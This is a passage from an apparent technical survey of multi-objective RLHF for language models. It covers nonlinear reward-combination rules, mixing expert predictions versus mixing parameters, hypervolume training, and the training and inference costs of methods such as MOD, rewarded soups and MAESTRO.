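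Rewarded soups and Rewards-in-Context don't directly optimize the weighted sum for intermediate preferences, so their results could in principle land in a dent in the Pareto front that MORLHF can't reach. Choosing at random between models on either side of the dent would still give higher average rewards, so reaching into the dent helps only users who care about the balance within each answer.

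## Nonlinear ways of combining rewards

In a weighted sum, a high score on one objective can make up for a low score on another. A developer who wants neither unsafe answers nor useless ones may prefer a nonlinear rule that gives more weight to whichever objective has a low score. The effect of such a rule depends on whether the developer applies it to each answer or to the model's average rewards. That choice also determines whether mixing experts can reproduce the result.

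### Rules that favour balance

The simplest rule is max-min, which maximizes the worst reward:

min(R₁, R₂)

The Tchebycheff rule needs an ideal point z, made up of the best achievable score on each objective. Usually no single model reaches all of these scores at once. The rule multiplies the shortfall on each objective by its preference and minimizes the largest product:

max( w₁(z₁ − R₁), w₂(z₂ − R₂) )

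All the pressure falls on one objective and switches abruptly when the other falls further behind. The smooth Tchebycheff rule softens the switch:

μ × log( exp(w₁(z₁ − R₁)/μ) + exp(w₂(z₂ − R₂)/μ) )

With a small μ, this is close to the largest product, and with a large μ, it ranks results almost the same way a weighted sum does.

Power means cover the same range with one number, p:

M_p = (w₁R₁^p + w₂R₂^p)^(1/p)

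At p = 1 this function is the weighted sum. It approaches the geometric mean as p falls towards 0 and the minimum as p goes to minus infinity. For p below 1 the function is concave, so extra reward on an objective counts for less as that objective's score rises.

These rules require more of the reward models than a weighted sum does. Shifting a reward model's arbitrary zero point never changes which result has the highest weighted sum, but it can change which has the highest minimum. Shi and colleagues' helpfulness expert scored 1.91 on helpfulness and −1.15 on harmlessness, and their harmlessness expert scored −0.83 and 1.62, so the harmlessness expert has the higher minimum. Adding 1 to every harmlessness score raises the helpfulness expert's minimum to −0.15 and leaves the harmlessness expert's at −0.83, so the helpfulness expert wins. The Tchebycheff rule avoids this because z shifts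 along with the scores, but the developer has to estimate z. Power means also need positive rewards, which most reward models don't give.

In return, the Tchebycheff rule follows a user's preferences more evenly. The table uses the flatter of the two made-up fronts from the discussion of uneven results (r₁^1.2 + r₂^1.2 = 1), with an ideal point of (1, 1).

| Preference vector | Weighted sum | Tchebycheff |
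|---|---|---|
| (0.5, 0.5) | (0.56, 0.56) | (0.56, 0.56) |
| (0.4, 0.6) | (0.12, 0.93) | (0.47, 0.65) |
| (0.3, 0.7) | (0.01, 0.99) | (0.38, 0.73) |
| (0.2, 0.8) | (0.00, 1.00) | (0.28, 0.82) |

A slider built on the Tchebycheff rule would therefore work much better on this front, even though the front has no dents.

### Each answer or the average

In the earlier example, a prompt has three possible answers with rewards (0, 1), (0.4, 0.4) and (1, 0), and the user wants an even balance. The table shows the score of each answer and of a coin toss between the two extremes, which is scored on its average rewards of (0.5, 0.5). The ideal point is (1, 1) and μ is 0.1.

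| Rule | Either extreme answer | Middle answer | Coin toss, from its averages |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weighted sum | 0.50 | 0.40 | 0.50 |
| Minimum | 0 | 0.40 | 0.50 |
| Geometric mean | 0 | 0.40 | 0.50 |
| Tchebycheff (lower is better) | 0.50 | 0.30 | 0.25 |
| Smooth Tchebycheff (lower is better) | 0.50 | 0.37 | 0.32 |

If the developer applies a rule to each answer and then averages, the coin toss scores the same as an extreme answer. Under the minimum rule that score is 0, so the middle answer wins with 0.40. If the developer averages the rewards first, the coin toss has a minimum of 0.50 and wins. The winner changes with the order in this way under all four nonlinear rules, while the weighted sum gives the same totals in either order.

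How strongly a rule favours the middle answer depends on its settings. At p = 0.9, a power mean gives each extreme answer a score of 0.46, so the extreme answers beat the middle one even when the rule scores each answer separately. The middle answer wins once p drops below about 0.76.

A developer can also apply the rule at a level in between, to the average rewards for each prompt. This lets the model choose at random between helpful and cautious responses to the same prompt, but it stops the model from being entirely helpful on some prompts and entirely cautious on others.

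### Why prediction mixing still works for averages

When a concave rule f combines average rewards, the model that maximizes f also maximizes a weighted sum of those rewards. The weights w are the gradient of f at R\*, that model's average rewards, so each weight is how much f rises per extra point on that objective.

1. Take any other achievable result R. The achievable set is convex if the model can randomize between responses, so every point on the line from R\* to R is achievable too.
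2. A small step of size t along that line changes f by about t × w · (R − R\*).
3. R\* is already the best result, so the change can't be positive. Therefore w · R is never more than w · R\*.

R\* thus has the highest weighted sum for the preference vector w, once w is rescaled so that its entries sum to 1. In the table of fronts, the Tchebycheff result for (0.2, 0.8) is also the weighted-sum result for about (0.45, 0.55). The minimum has no gradient where the two rewards are equal, but the argument still works there if some vector between the gradients on either side is used in place of the gradient.

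The argument still holds with the KL penalty, since the penalized front has no dents either. Mixing the experts' predictions can therefore produce the best model. If the gradient's entries sum to c instead of 1, the mix must also include the starting model's probabilities, raised to the power 1 − c.

The developer still needs a preference vector, and the right one depends on the result they want. Suppose the last of the three answers scores (0.8, 0) instead of (1, 0), the starting model gives all three answers the same probability, and β is 0.1. An even mix of perfect experts has average rewards of (0.25, 0.66), so the first objective has the lower reward. Raising its preference to 0.57 gives (0.43, 0.43), which is the best max-min result under the penalty. Without any training beyond that of the experts, a developer could find this preference by trying several vectors, scoring the responses,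 and each time raising the preference for the objective with the lower reward.

The right preference vector for max-min is also the one that minimizes the best achievable penalized weighted sum. In the example, that sum is 0.445 at an even split and 0.431 at a weight of 0.57. Max-min is thus a game in which an opponent picks the preferences that make this sum as low as possible, and the model responds as well as it can.

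### Methods that search for the preferences

Max-min RLHF applies the worst-case rule to groups of people. Each group has its own reward model, and training tries to raise the average reward of the worst-off group. Unlike in a weighted sum, the group's size doesn't matter. This protects minorities, but a tiny group, or one with a badly calibrated reward model, can control training. MAESTRO similarly trains on the preference vectors with low returns, though its minimum is over preference vectors, not groups.

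Projection optimization (Xiong and Singh, 2025) replaces a nonlinear goal with a series of weighted-sum problems. Each round uses the results so far to compute a new preference vector, and a model for that vector produces the next result. If the experts already exist, mixing their predictions can handle each round without further training.

At each decoding step, robust multi-objective decoding (RMOD), from Son and colleagues, finds the worst-case preference vector for the text so far and uses that vector to choose the continuation. The preferences can therefore differ between prompts and change in the middle of a response, unlike in a fixed mix.

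Recomputing the preferences at each step also changes what the system optimises. A coin toss between extremes is a good max-min solution for averages, but only if the model sticks to the outcome. If the toss favours helpfulness and the model starts writing the fully helpful answer, harmlessness then looks neglected, so the next worst-case vector favours it and pulls the response back towards a compromise. The results should therefore fall somewhere between those of the average rule and the per-answer rule, and many users would probably prefer them to a coin toss.

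All three approaches depend on accurate reward estimates and, where they mix experts, on the conditions that limit ordinary prediction mixing.

### Rules that score each answer

If the rule scores each answer separately, the ideal model is the starting model times exp(s(y)/β), where s(y) is the nonlinear score of response y. In general, no fixed mix of experts equals this model. In the original three-answer example with β at 0.1, the ideal model for the minimum rule gives the middle answer 96% of the time. An even mix of perfect experts gives it 15.5% of the time, and every other preference vector does worse.

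The experts alone aren't enough to fix this afterwards, because they determine each reward only up to an unknown constant for each prompt, and those constants can change which of two rewards is lower. The developer needs the reward models themselves, either to train on the new score or to choose among finished answers. Choosing among finished answers can take little compute. If a starting model gives the three answers equal probability, four samples include the middle answer about 80% of the time, and picking the sample with the highest minimum reward then finds it.

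Lu and Jiang compared nine methods for training language models, including smooth Tchebycheff, in a framework that turns each answer's rewards into a single score. On the maths task, 19 of 30 runs with REINFORCE, a basic reinforcement learning algorithm, showed interference, and accuracy was the objective that declined in all 19. Eighteen of those runs used two Qwen2.5 models.

The Tchebycheff rule's performance depended on the model. On Qwen3-1.7B-Base, only the equally weighted sum showed interference, losing 0.20 from its peak accuracy, so the Tchebycheff rule did better. On both Qwen2.5 models, the Tchebycheff rule lost at least 0.10 from its peak. On Qwen2.5-1.5B-Base it finished at about 0.44, slightly above the 0.42 of COVER, Lu and Jiang's own method, but its answers were three to four times as long. These figures come from single runs, and the weighted sum's final accuracy varied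 by 0.03 to 0.05 between seeds, which is more than the 0.02 gap.

The decline is a little surprising in light of Lu and Jiang's covariance law, which applies to any per-answer score. Suppose every reward is 0 or 1 and the score is the minimum, so an answer gets 1 only if it passes on everything. The covariance of accuracy with that score is

P(pass on everything) × (1 − P(accurate))

This is never negative, and the same holds for the other objectives, so a small enough step should not lower any of them. This protection is weaker under the smooth rule, which also gives partial credit for passing some objectives, and in real training, which takes many larger steps. Under the strict minimum, if no sampled answer passes on every objective, all the answers score 0 and the model learns nothing from them.

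Other tests on language models are scarce, and the Panacea comparison found almost no difference between the Tchebycheff rule and weighted sums.

### When nonlinear rules make PPO unstable

The appendix of *Preference Conditioned Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning* describes four attempts to build nonlinearity into PPO, all of which hurt training. The experiments used control tasks such as simulated robots, and networks with two hidden layers of 64 units. The paper explains the failures but reports no scores for them.

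The explanations focus on PPO's clipping, which limits how much each update can change an action's probability (20% in these experiments). Clipping works as intended when each update pushes an action's probability up or down in proportion to the action's advantage, meaning how much better the action turned out than expected. A nonlinear function changes the size of that push from one batch of data to the next, so the same limit can be too loose in one direction and too tight in another.

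- A log-sum-exp of the objectives' PPO losses, similar to the smooth Tchebycheff formula, had no good setting. Mild versions behaved like a weighted sum, and strong ones put nearly all the pressure on one objective.
- Another version added a bonus for the gap between the current expected return and a better result found earlier. The gap is the same for every action in a given situation, so it tells the agent nothing about which action to choose.
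- Nash weighting makes each preference inversely proportional to the objective's lead over its worst value. If the true lead is 0.1 and the estimate is off by 0.05 either way, the preference ranges from 6.7 to 20 before rescaling. Limiting or smoothing the preferences restored stability but removed the benefit.
- A hybrid version applied the nonlinear function only where clipping was inactive. Objectives kept switching between the two cases, which caused abrupt changes in the updates.

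The first failure is weaker evidence against smooth Tchebycheff than it looks. The method is meant to emphasize the objective that is doing worst, but the paper's formula, as printed, is a smooth maximum of quantities that PPO tries to increase, so it emphasizes the objective with the largest gain. Those quantities also measure improvement within the current update, not overall performance on each objective, so an objective with a very poor average can look fine. The Nash version is closer to maximizing a concave function of the averages, because its preferences are the gradient of such a function. Its problem was the noise from re-estimating those preferences at every step. Changing them slowly between updates, while PPO optimizes an ordinary weighted sum, would avoid much of this noise.

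A developer can also put the nonlinear function into the reward and leave PPO unchanged. Jiang, Wang and colleagues (2026) did this in *GraphAllocBench* for an agent that takes the preference vector as an input and divides a simulated city's resources among competing needs. They tried weighted sums, the ordinary and smooth Tchebycheff rules, and a related method called penalty boundary intersection. They found that smooth Tchebycheff gave the most reliable hypervolume on fronts with large dents, but they report no scores for that comparison.

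Jiang and colleagues rescaled every objective to run from 0 to 1, using the best value seen so far as the ideal point. The ideal point moves whenever the agent finds a better value. They acknowledge that this can make training unstable for a while, but the agent still learned.

In their published results, the agent reached 100% of the best possible hypervolume on the simplest problem, but only 28% on a two-objective problem with sudden jumps in reward and 30% on a five-objective one. Each was still the highest score among the four methods tested. On the two-objective problem, the standard deviation over five runs was 21 percentage points, so the ranking is uncertain.

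The two studies don't really conflict, because one changed PPO's loss and the other changed its reward, which PPO can handle like any other reward. The city benchmark also suits nonlinear rules unusually well, because Jiang and colleagues evaluate one final allocation per preference vector from a deterministic agent, so nothing fills the dents in the front. A language model's front usually averages over thousands of prompts, so the Tchebycheff rule offers less benefit there.

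### Changing the preferences during training

Lu and colleagues change the emphasis during training without fixing a nonlinear function in advance. In their hypervolume-guided method, the factor that multiplies the whole reward is

0.5 + 1.5 × tanh(ΔHV)

where ΔHV is how much the latest checkpoint added to the hypervolume. The factor lies between 0.5 and 2. On their maths task, Lu and colleagues compared the method with ordinary training at three balances and with three training algorithms. It was better on accuracy, length and clarity together in four of the nine comparisons. The balanced setting received the largest factors but gave worse results than the other two, which they put down to overly aggressive updates.

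Their gradient-based method drops the user's preferences and sets its own. After each batch it computes

I_i = g_i · (g₁ + g₂ + …)

where g_i is the direction in which the parameters would have to move to improve objective i. It multiplies the preference for objective i by exp(ηI_i/μ), where η and μ are settings of the method, and rescales the preferences to sum to 1. An objective gains influence if its gradient is large or if improving it also helps the others. Suppose g₁ = (2, 0) and g₂ = (−1, 1). Then I₁ is 2 and I₂ is 0, so with η/μ at 0.5 an even split becomes (0.73, 0.27), even though the two objectives pull against each other. This can neglect the objective that is losing, which is the opposite of max-min.

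In the maths experiments, the preference for conciseness dropped to about 0.2, and most of the difference went to accuracy. The table compares the method with an equally weighted sum. Each entry is an average over the points on a front.

| Training algorithm | Preferences | Accuracy | Tokens per answer | Clarity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GRPO | Fixed, equal | 0.830 | 861 | 0.960 |
| GRPO | Gradient-based | 0.836 | 650 | 0.980 |
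| REINFORCE | Fixed, equal | 0.760 | 1,336 | 0.850 |
| REINFORCE | Gradient-based | 0.802 | 1,202 | 0.868 |
| RLOO | Fixed, equal | 0.820 | 847 | 0.937 |
| RLOO | Gradient-based | 0.820 | 701 | 0.980 |

The gradient-based method was at least as good on every measure, and it reached its front about six training steps sooner on average, out of roughly 70. But the training setup mattered more than the preferences. The method's theory holds only if the update is a plain sum over objectives, so Lu and colleagues left out the KL penalty, nearly disabled clipping and used a different learning-rate schedule. In the setup they used for the hypervolume-guided method, REINFORCE with fixed equal preferences scored 0.798 on accuracy and 0.994 on clarity with 872 tokens. Its responses were much shorter and clearer than those from the gradient-based method, with almost the same accuracy.

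Lu and colleagues also found little benefit for Ministral 8B and Llama 3.1 8B, where shortening answers reduces accuracy regardless of the preferences. The gradient-based method doesn't take preferences from the user, so it could produce at most one good point on a front. Offering a range of trade-offs would still require one of the other approaches.

### Training for hypervolume directly

Hypervolume depends on a set of models, so a developer can also train the models together to maximize it. Mukherjee, Lalitha and colleagues (2024), in *Multi-Objective Alignment of Large Language Models Through Hypervolume Maximization*, call this approach HaM. It trains five output layers, or heads, on one shared network, so the five variants take up little more space than a single model. The user chooses among the heads instead of supplying a preference vector.

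HaM doesn't use reinforcement learning. Each head gets a score on each objective, which is the log-probability it gives to existing responses, weighted by their rewards and rescaled to lie between 0 and 1. If the first head scores (a₁, b₁) and the second (a₂, b₂), training maximizes

a₁b₁ + a₂b₂ − min(a₁, a₂) × min(b₁, b₂)

which is the area their two rectangles cover together. Two identical heads at (0.5, 0.5) cover 0.25, while heads at (0.6, 0.4) and (0.4, 0.6) cover 0.32. The formula therefore rewards heads for being different as well as good. With more heads, it adds and subtracts the overlaps of every possible group, so five heads need 31 terms and twenty would need over a million.

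This goal is closely related to max-min. Hypervolume is proportional to an average over random preference vectors, using for each vector the head whose lowest ratio of score to preference is highest. Maximizing hypervolume is like serving many max-min users at once who each want a different balance of rewards.

Maximizing the area gives little weight to the ends of a front. If the achievable scores lie on the straight line from (0, 1) to (1, 0), the best two heads are at (0.33, 0.67) and (0.67, 0.33), and the best five are evenly spaced from (0.17, 0.83) to (0.83, 0.17). Neither set includes a head trained for a user who cares only about harmlessness.

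Mukherjee and colleagues tested HaM with OPT models of 350 million and 6.7 billion parameters on four sets of objectives, using small reward models. Each comparison had three versions, one of which added training on newly generated responses. HaM's front dominated that of Rewards-in-Context in 8 of 12 comparisons, and that of models trained on a weighted sum of the same scores in 8 of 12. On helpfulness against harmlessness, it dominated Rewards-in-Context only once, and in one version no method dominated another. Using eight heads instead of four also gave a clearly better front.

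The heads did learn different behaviour. When a user asked how to reach Kim Kardashian so that she could be the mother of their child, a head that leaned towards helpfulness offered to pass on a message, while one that leaned towards harmlessness asked the user's age and how long they had been thinking about this.

Mukherjee and colleagues didn't compare HaM with rewarded soups or MORLHF, the methods that matter most for choosing between mixing and training, because Rewards-in-Context had already beaten both in its developers' tests. Later studies found that rewarded soups beat Rewards-in-Context on dialogue, so HaM's lead over Rewards-in-Context doesn't show that HaM would beat parameter mixing.

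Their plots are also hard to compare with others. They sorted 200 prompts into clusters and plotted one point for every combination of model and cluster, so a front can consist of points from the clusters that are easiest for each objective. Users could not expect the balance at such a point across all their prompts.

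## What each approach costs to train and to run

Every alternative to per-preference training saves training time, but some of them cost more each time a user asks a question.

In the table, M is the number of objectives and N is the number of preference vectors. A pass means running a model once to get its probabilities for the next token. The attention cache stores a model's intermediate results for the text so far, so the model doesn't have to recompute them for every new token.

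| Approach | Training runs | Models stored | Passes per token | Caches per user | Work when a preference changes | Can users with different preferences share a batch? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Per-preference training | N | N | 1 | 1 | Switch models, or train a new one | Only with adapters |
| Parameter mixing | M | M | 1 | 1 | Average the parameters again | Only with adapters |
| Prediction mixing | M | M | M | M | Change the exponents | Yes |
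| Frozen model with M reward models (GenARM) | M, small | 1 large, M small | 1 large, M small | 1 large, M small | Change the exponents | Yes |
| Frozen model with one conditioned reward model (PARM) | 1, small | 1 large, 1 small | 1 large, 1 small | 1 large, 1 small | Recompute a small matrix | Yes, with one such matrix per user |
| Conditioned model, preference in the prompt | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | Change the prompt | Yes |
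| Conditioned model, preference in the adapters | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | Change the adapters' strengths | Yes, with separate strengths per user |

The numbers of trained and running models come from Shi and colleagues, Lin and colleagues, and Lee and colleagues. The other columns follow from how the methods work.

Storing N models takes little extra space if they are low-rank adapters on a shared model. A 7-billion-parameter model takes up about 14 GB at 16 bits per parameter. Lee and colleagues trained adapters of rank 64. If these modify two matrices in each of Llama 2's 32 layers, which is a common choice, one adapter takes up about 67 MB. Eleven of them need 0.7 GB on top of the shared model, so the main burden of per-preference training is the training itself rather than storage.

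### Training hours

Lee and colleagues report the total training time for harmlessness and helpfulness on BeaverTails, with the 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 on an A100 GPU. The last column shows each total divided by the time for one PPO run.

| Method | GPU hours | Equivalent PPO runs |
|---|---|---|
| MORLHF, 11 preference vectors | 101.94 | 11.0 |
| Panacea | 20.37 | 2.2 |
| Rewards-in-Context | 20.12 | 2.2 |
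| Bone Soup | at least 18.78 | at least 2.0 |
| Rewarded soups | 18.53 | 2.0 |
| MAESTRO | 8.95 | 1.0 |

MORLHF trains eleven models and rewarded soups trains two. Both average 9.27 hours of training per model, so a run takes the same time regardless of how it weights the rewards.

The totals apparently leave out the supervised training that comes before PPO. If both included one shared stage of S hours, and each PPO run took r hours, then S + 11r = 101.94 and S + 2r = 18.53. This gives S ≈ 0, although the shared starting model trains for 20,000 steps on example answers. Rewards-in-Context also begins with 20,000 supervised steps, and its total probably includes them. It may therefore take no more training time than rewarded soups if supervised training is counted for both.

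Bone Soup's figure is a lower bound because it excludes the search for the blend setting. That search uses short runs of two experts at each of three settings and could add about 11 hours.

MAESTRO trains in 0.3 hours less than one expert, even though it answers 8 extra prompts for every 64 it trains on. The difference is small, and the two probably take about the same time. A conditioned model with a fixed distribution of preferences can take longer than its single run suggests if several distributions are tried. Trying three, as Lee and colleagues did, would take about 27 hours at the same speed, more than training two experts. MAESTRO also had the largest hypervolume on this task, so the fastest method to train did not produce a worse front in this comparison.

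The training time saved by mixing grows quickly with the number of objectives. At the usual spacing of 0.1, three objectives need 66 preference vectors and four need 286. At 9.27 hours per run, training a model for each vector would take about 610 hours for three objectives and 2,650 hours for four. Mixing needs only one expert per objective, which would take about 28 hours for three and 37 hours for four.

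The training algorithm can matter as much as the number of runs. Shi and colleagues used three workers for 18 hours to train with PPO and two workers for 3 hours to train with DPO, all on RTX A6000 GPUs. If those times are per model, PPO took nine times as many worker-hours as DPO, and eleven MODPO models would take 66 worker-hours, compared with 108 for two PPO experts. These comparisons are rough because the tasks were different and the DPO dataset had only 10,000 examples. The gap was smaller in Zhou and colleagues' safety experiment, where a PPO run took 3.4 times as long as a MODPO run.

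### What prediction mixing costs per token

Karmakar and colleagues measured how fast several systems write with a 7-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model and three objectives.

| System | Tokens per second | Time per token, relative to the frozen model |
|---|---|---|
| Frozen model alone | 24.5 | 1.0 |
| MOD | 8.08 | 3.0 |
| Swiss-Knife, one scorer | 4.83 | 5.1 |
| ARGS | 4.05 | 6.0 |
| Swiss-Knife, three scorers | 2.13 | 11.5 |

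A 128-token reply takes about 5 seconds from the frozen model, 16 from MOD and 60 from Swiss-Knife with three scorers. MOD's quality scores in this study look unreliable, but its speed matches the 8.17 tokens per second expected from three passes per token, so combining the probabilities takes almost no time.

If the time per token grows linearly with the number of scorers, the two Swiss-Knife speeds imply that each scorer adds about 130 milliseconds per token and everything else takes about 76 milliseconds. Most of the delay therefore comes from scoring seven candidates with every adapter.

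With three 7-billion-parameter reward models, Xu and colleagues' GenARM would make four passes per token. If each pass ran at the speed of Karmakar and colleagues' frozen model, GenARM would generate about 6 tokens per second. PARM would make two passes per token and generate about 12 tokens per second. These speeds are estimates from counting passes, not measurements.

### Sharing a base model saves memory

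Shi and colleagues suggest reducing MOD's memory use by storing the experts as low-rank adapters on one base model, or by spreading them over several machines. Adapters reduce the storage needed for three experts from 42 GB to about 14.2 GB.

Adapters don't reduce the computation unless the experts differ only in their last layers. An adapter in the early layers changes their output, so the later layers receive different inputs for each expert and have to run again. A rank-64 adapter adds only about 3% to the multiplications in the matrix it modifies, so nearly all the work is in the base model, which has to run once per expert. If tuning changed only the last quarter of the network, three experts could share the first three quarters and need 1.5 passes instead of 3.

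The attention caches don't shrink either, because each expert has its own intermediate results. For the 7-billion-parameter Llama 2, a cache takes about 0.5 MB per token, or 0.5 GB for a 1,000-token conversation. The table estimates how many such conversations fit on a GPU with 80 GB of memory, ignoring other uses of memory.

| Setup | Parameters | Caches per conversation | Conversations that fit |
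|---|---|---|---|
| One merged or conditioned model | 14 GB | 0.5 GB | 126 |
| Three experts as adapters | 14.2 GB | 1.6 GB | 42 |
| Three full experts | 42 GB | 1.6 GB | 24 |

Running the experts on separate GPUs removes most of the delay. Each GPU computes one expert's probabilities, and the system combines them before any expert starts on the next token. The probabilities for Llama 2's 32,000-token vocabulary take up only 64 KB per expert, so sending them is quick, but no step can finish before the slowest expert does. With three experts, the system could reply almost as fast as a single model, but it would occupy three GPUs.

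A single GPU can also run the three experts side by side, as if three users had sent the same text. This adds little delay when the GPU has spare capacity. On a busy server, each user takes up three places in the batch, so the server can handle only about a third as many users.

### Changing the preference and sharing a batch

At run time, prediction mixing has the advantage that the system can change the exponents in the middle of a reply and keep all its caches, because the experts' computations don't depend on the preference vector. Robust multi-objective decoding relies on this because it picks new preferences at every token.

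With the other approaches, changing the preference usually makes the cache unusable, because the new model differs from the one that produced it. A merged model, for example, has to process the whole conversation again. Merging two rank-64 adapters of the size above takes only about as many multiplications as generating 20 tokens.

A preference in the prompt has the same effect on the cache. Lee and colleagues put the percentages at the start of the input, followed by about 50 words of instructions, so when the percentages change, the server has to process everything after them again. Putting the instructions first would let a server reuse its work on them for all users.

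Batching raises a similar problem. A GPU is fast partly because it multiplies many users' texts by the same matrix at once, which it can't do if every user has a differently merged model. A server can avoid this by leaving the adapters unmerged, running the shared base model on the whole batch, and adding each adapter's output in the proportions each user requested. The result is the same as averaging the experts' full parameters, since each layer's output is linear in its matrix. Two adapters add about 6% more multiplications in the modified matrices. The slowdown could be larger, because moving data in memory often limits a GPU more than multiplication does.

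The same method works for per-preference adapters, where each user needs only one, but not for experts whose parameters have all changed, because each would need a full set of matrices.

### When the saved training hours run out

Parameter mixing adds almost nothing at run time, so it keeps its training advantage for good. Prediction mixing gradually loses its advantage over per-preference training because it makes M − 1 extra passes for every token. The two cost the same when the extra passes have used up the training hours saved:

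tokens = hours saved × 3,600 × tokens per second / (M − 1)

With two objectives, mixing saves 101.94 − 18.53 = 83.4 hours of training. At 24.5 tokens per second, break-even comes at 83.4 × 3,600 × 24.5 = 7.4 million tokens. The table gives other cases at the same speed. The PPO rows use 9.27 hours per run. The MODPO row uses Zhou and colleagues' figure of 4 hours, and the same time for the DPO experts.

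| Case | Training hours saved | Break-even tokens | Replies of 128 tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 objectives, 11 vectors, PPO | 83.4 | 7.4 million | 57,000 |
| 2 objectives, 11 vectors, MODPO | 36 | 3.2 million | 25,000 |
| 3 objectives, 13 vectors, PPO | 92.7 | 4.1 million | 32,000 |
| 3 objectives, 66 vectors, PPO | 584 | 25.7 million | 201,000 |

These numbers are small for a public chatbot, but a server handling many users at once generates far more than 24.5 tokens per second. At an assumed 1,000 tokens per second, the first case breaks even at 300 million tokens, or 2.3 million replies. At either speed, the break-even point comes when the single models would have kept one GPU busy for 83.4 hours, about three and a half days. By then, mixing has used up the GPU time it saved by not training all eleven models.

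The calculation treats an hour on any GPU as equal, though the training and generation figures come from different studies. It also assumes the developer trains only once, but every new version of a reward model requires retraining, which delays the break-even point. A research group that wants to try hundreds of balances on a few thousand prompts will probably never reach it.

Prediction mixing has no such period of savings over a conditioned model such as MAESTRO, which takes less training than two experts and needs only one pass per token. Mixing can still take less compute when the experts already exist, for instance because others have released them, or when the developer expects to add objectives, since each new objective requires only one more expert.

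### Ways to cut the running cost

The simplest way to avoid the extra passes is to average the experts' parameters instead of their predictions, as rewarded soups does. The loss in Pareto front quality can be small. In Xie and colleagues' tests with small models and small scorers, rewarded soups stayed within 3% of MOD's hypervolume.

Averaging doesn't help a developer who lacks the resources to tune the large model at all, but small tuned models can guide a large frozen one. The table shows how many billions of parameters run for each token with a 65-billion-parameter large model and 7-billion-parameter small ones, the sizes that Lin and colleagues used for PARM.

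| Method | 2 objectives | 5 objectives |
|---|---|---|
| MOD with large experts | 130 | 325 |
| Large model guided by small experts | 86 | 107 |
| GenARM | 79 | 100 |
| PARM | 72 | 72 |
| One merged or conditioned large model | 65 | 65 |

The second row includes the small starting model, which the formula divides by. Lin and colleagues' count for this method leaves it out.

All three guided methods take much less computation to run than several large experts, and PARM's advantage over GenARM is only 9% with two objectives. When the reward models are as large as the frozen model, PARM needs two passes instead of GenARM's three with two objectives, and GenARM takes more computation than MOD. The guided methods save more computation in training, since each training step on a 7-billion-parameter model takes roughly a ninth of the computation of a step on the larger model. With a single objective,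 Xu and colleagues found that GenARM matched DPO, so guidance need not reduce quality much.

Speculative decoding cuts the delay without changing the output. A small model drafts several tokens, and the large model checks them all in one pass, which takes little longer than a pass for one token if the GPU has spare capacity. With MOD, each expert would check the draft, and the system would keep the drafted tokens until one differs from the token with the highest product. It would then use the token with the highest product instead and start a new draft.

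Suppose three experts check four drafted tokens at a time, drafting one token takes a fifth of a pass, and each round yields three tokens on average. A round then takes 0.8 + 3 = 3.8 passes, or about 1.3 per token instead of the 3 needed without drafting. The experts still process every token, including the rejected ones, so the total computation doesn't fall and a fully loaded server gains little. In Swiss-Knife, Karmakar and colleagues borrow the pairing of a small drafting model with a large checking model, but they leave out the step that accepts or rejects tokens, so the output depends on what the small model writes.

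### Training on the mixture's own responses

A developer could also run the extra passes only once, to generate responses from the mixture and train a model on them. Li, Zhang and colleagues (2025) do part of this with SIPO in *Self-Improvement Towards Pareto Optimality*, though they aim to improve the Pareto front rather than reduce computation.

In DPO data, the objectives often favour different responses to the same prompt. This happens in 54% of response pairs in BeaverTails, and in 12% to 18% of those in HelpSteer, depending on the number of objectives. In an experiment using equal-sized datasets with 0%, 30%, 60% and 90% conflicting pairs, the fronts of both MODPO and rewarded soups built from DPO experts moved inwards as the share of conflicting pairs rose. At 90%, the soups performed close to the untuned model.

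SIPO replaces the conflicting comparisons with ones that all the objectives agree on.

1. The developer trains one DPO expert per objective.
2. The experts write responses to each training prompt together, using MOD at several preference vectors.
3. The same mixture reviews each response for flaws and rewrites it.
4. The system keeps a rewrite only if the experts, and averages of their parameters, all rate it above both original responses. If several pass, it keeps the one with the highest average rating.
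5. Each expert trains again with DPO to prefer the new response to the originals.

Li and colleagues report average gains of 2.1 in helpfulness reward and 3.0 in harmlessness reward over the methods they compared, using 7-billion-parameter models on BeaverTails. Training takes two DPO runs per objective instead of one, and it also requires generating text. With five preference vectors, for example, each prompt needs 15 texts (five responses, five reviews and five rewrites), and every token takes M passes.

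SIPO doesn't reduce the computation needed to serve users, because it ends with one expert per objective and mainly uses MOD to combine them. Li and colleagues also combined the improved experts by averaging their parameters, which requires only one forward pass per token. SIPO may also narrow the range of balances between objectives, because it trains every expert to prefer the same new responses, and in their test, datasets with fewer conflicts gave better but shorter fronts.

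The developer could go further by distilling the mixture into a single model. This would mean choosing random preference vectors, generating responses for them with MOD, and training one model to reproduce each response with its vector in the prompt. Rewards-in-Context generates 20,000 responses in its second stage. At 128 tokens each, the same number from MOD would be 2.6 million tokens, about a third of the break-even figure for two objectives. The single model would learn the mixture's mistakes as well as how it balances the objectives, and if the developer has to train the experts first, training a conditioned model directly on the rewards takes less compute. Distillation makes most sense for a developer who has ready-made experts but no reward models, since MOD can generate the training responses without reward models.
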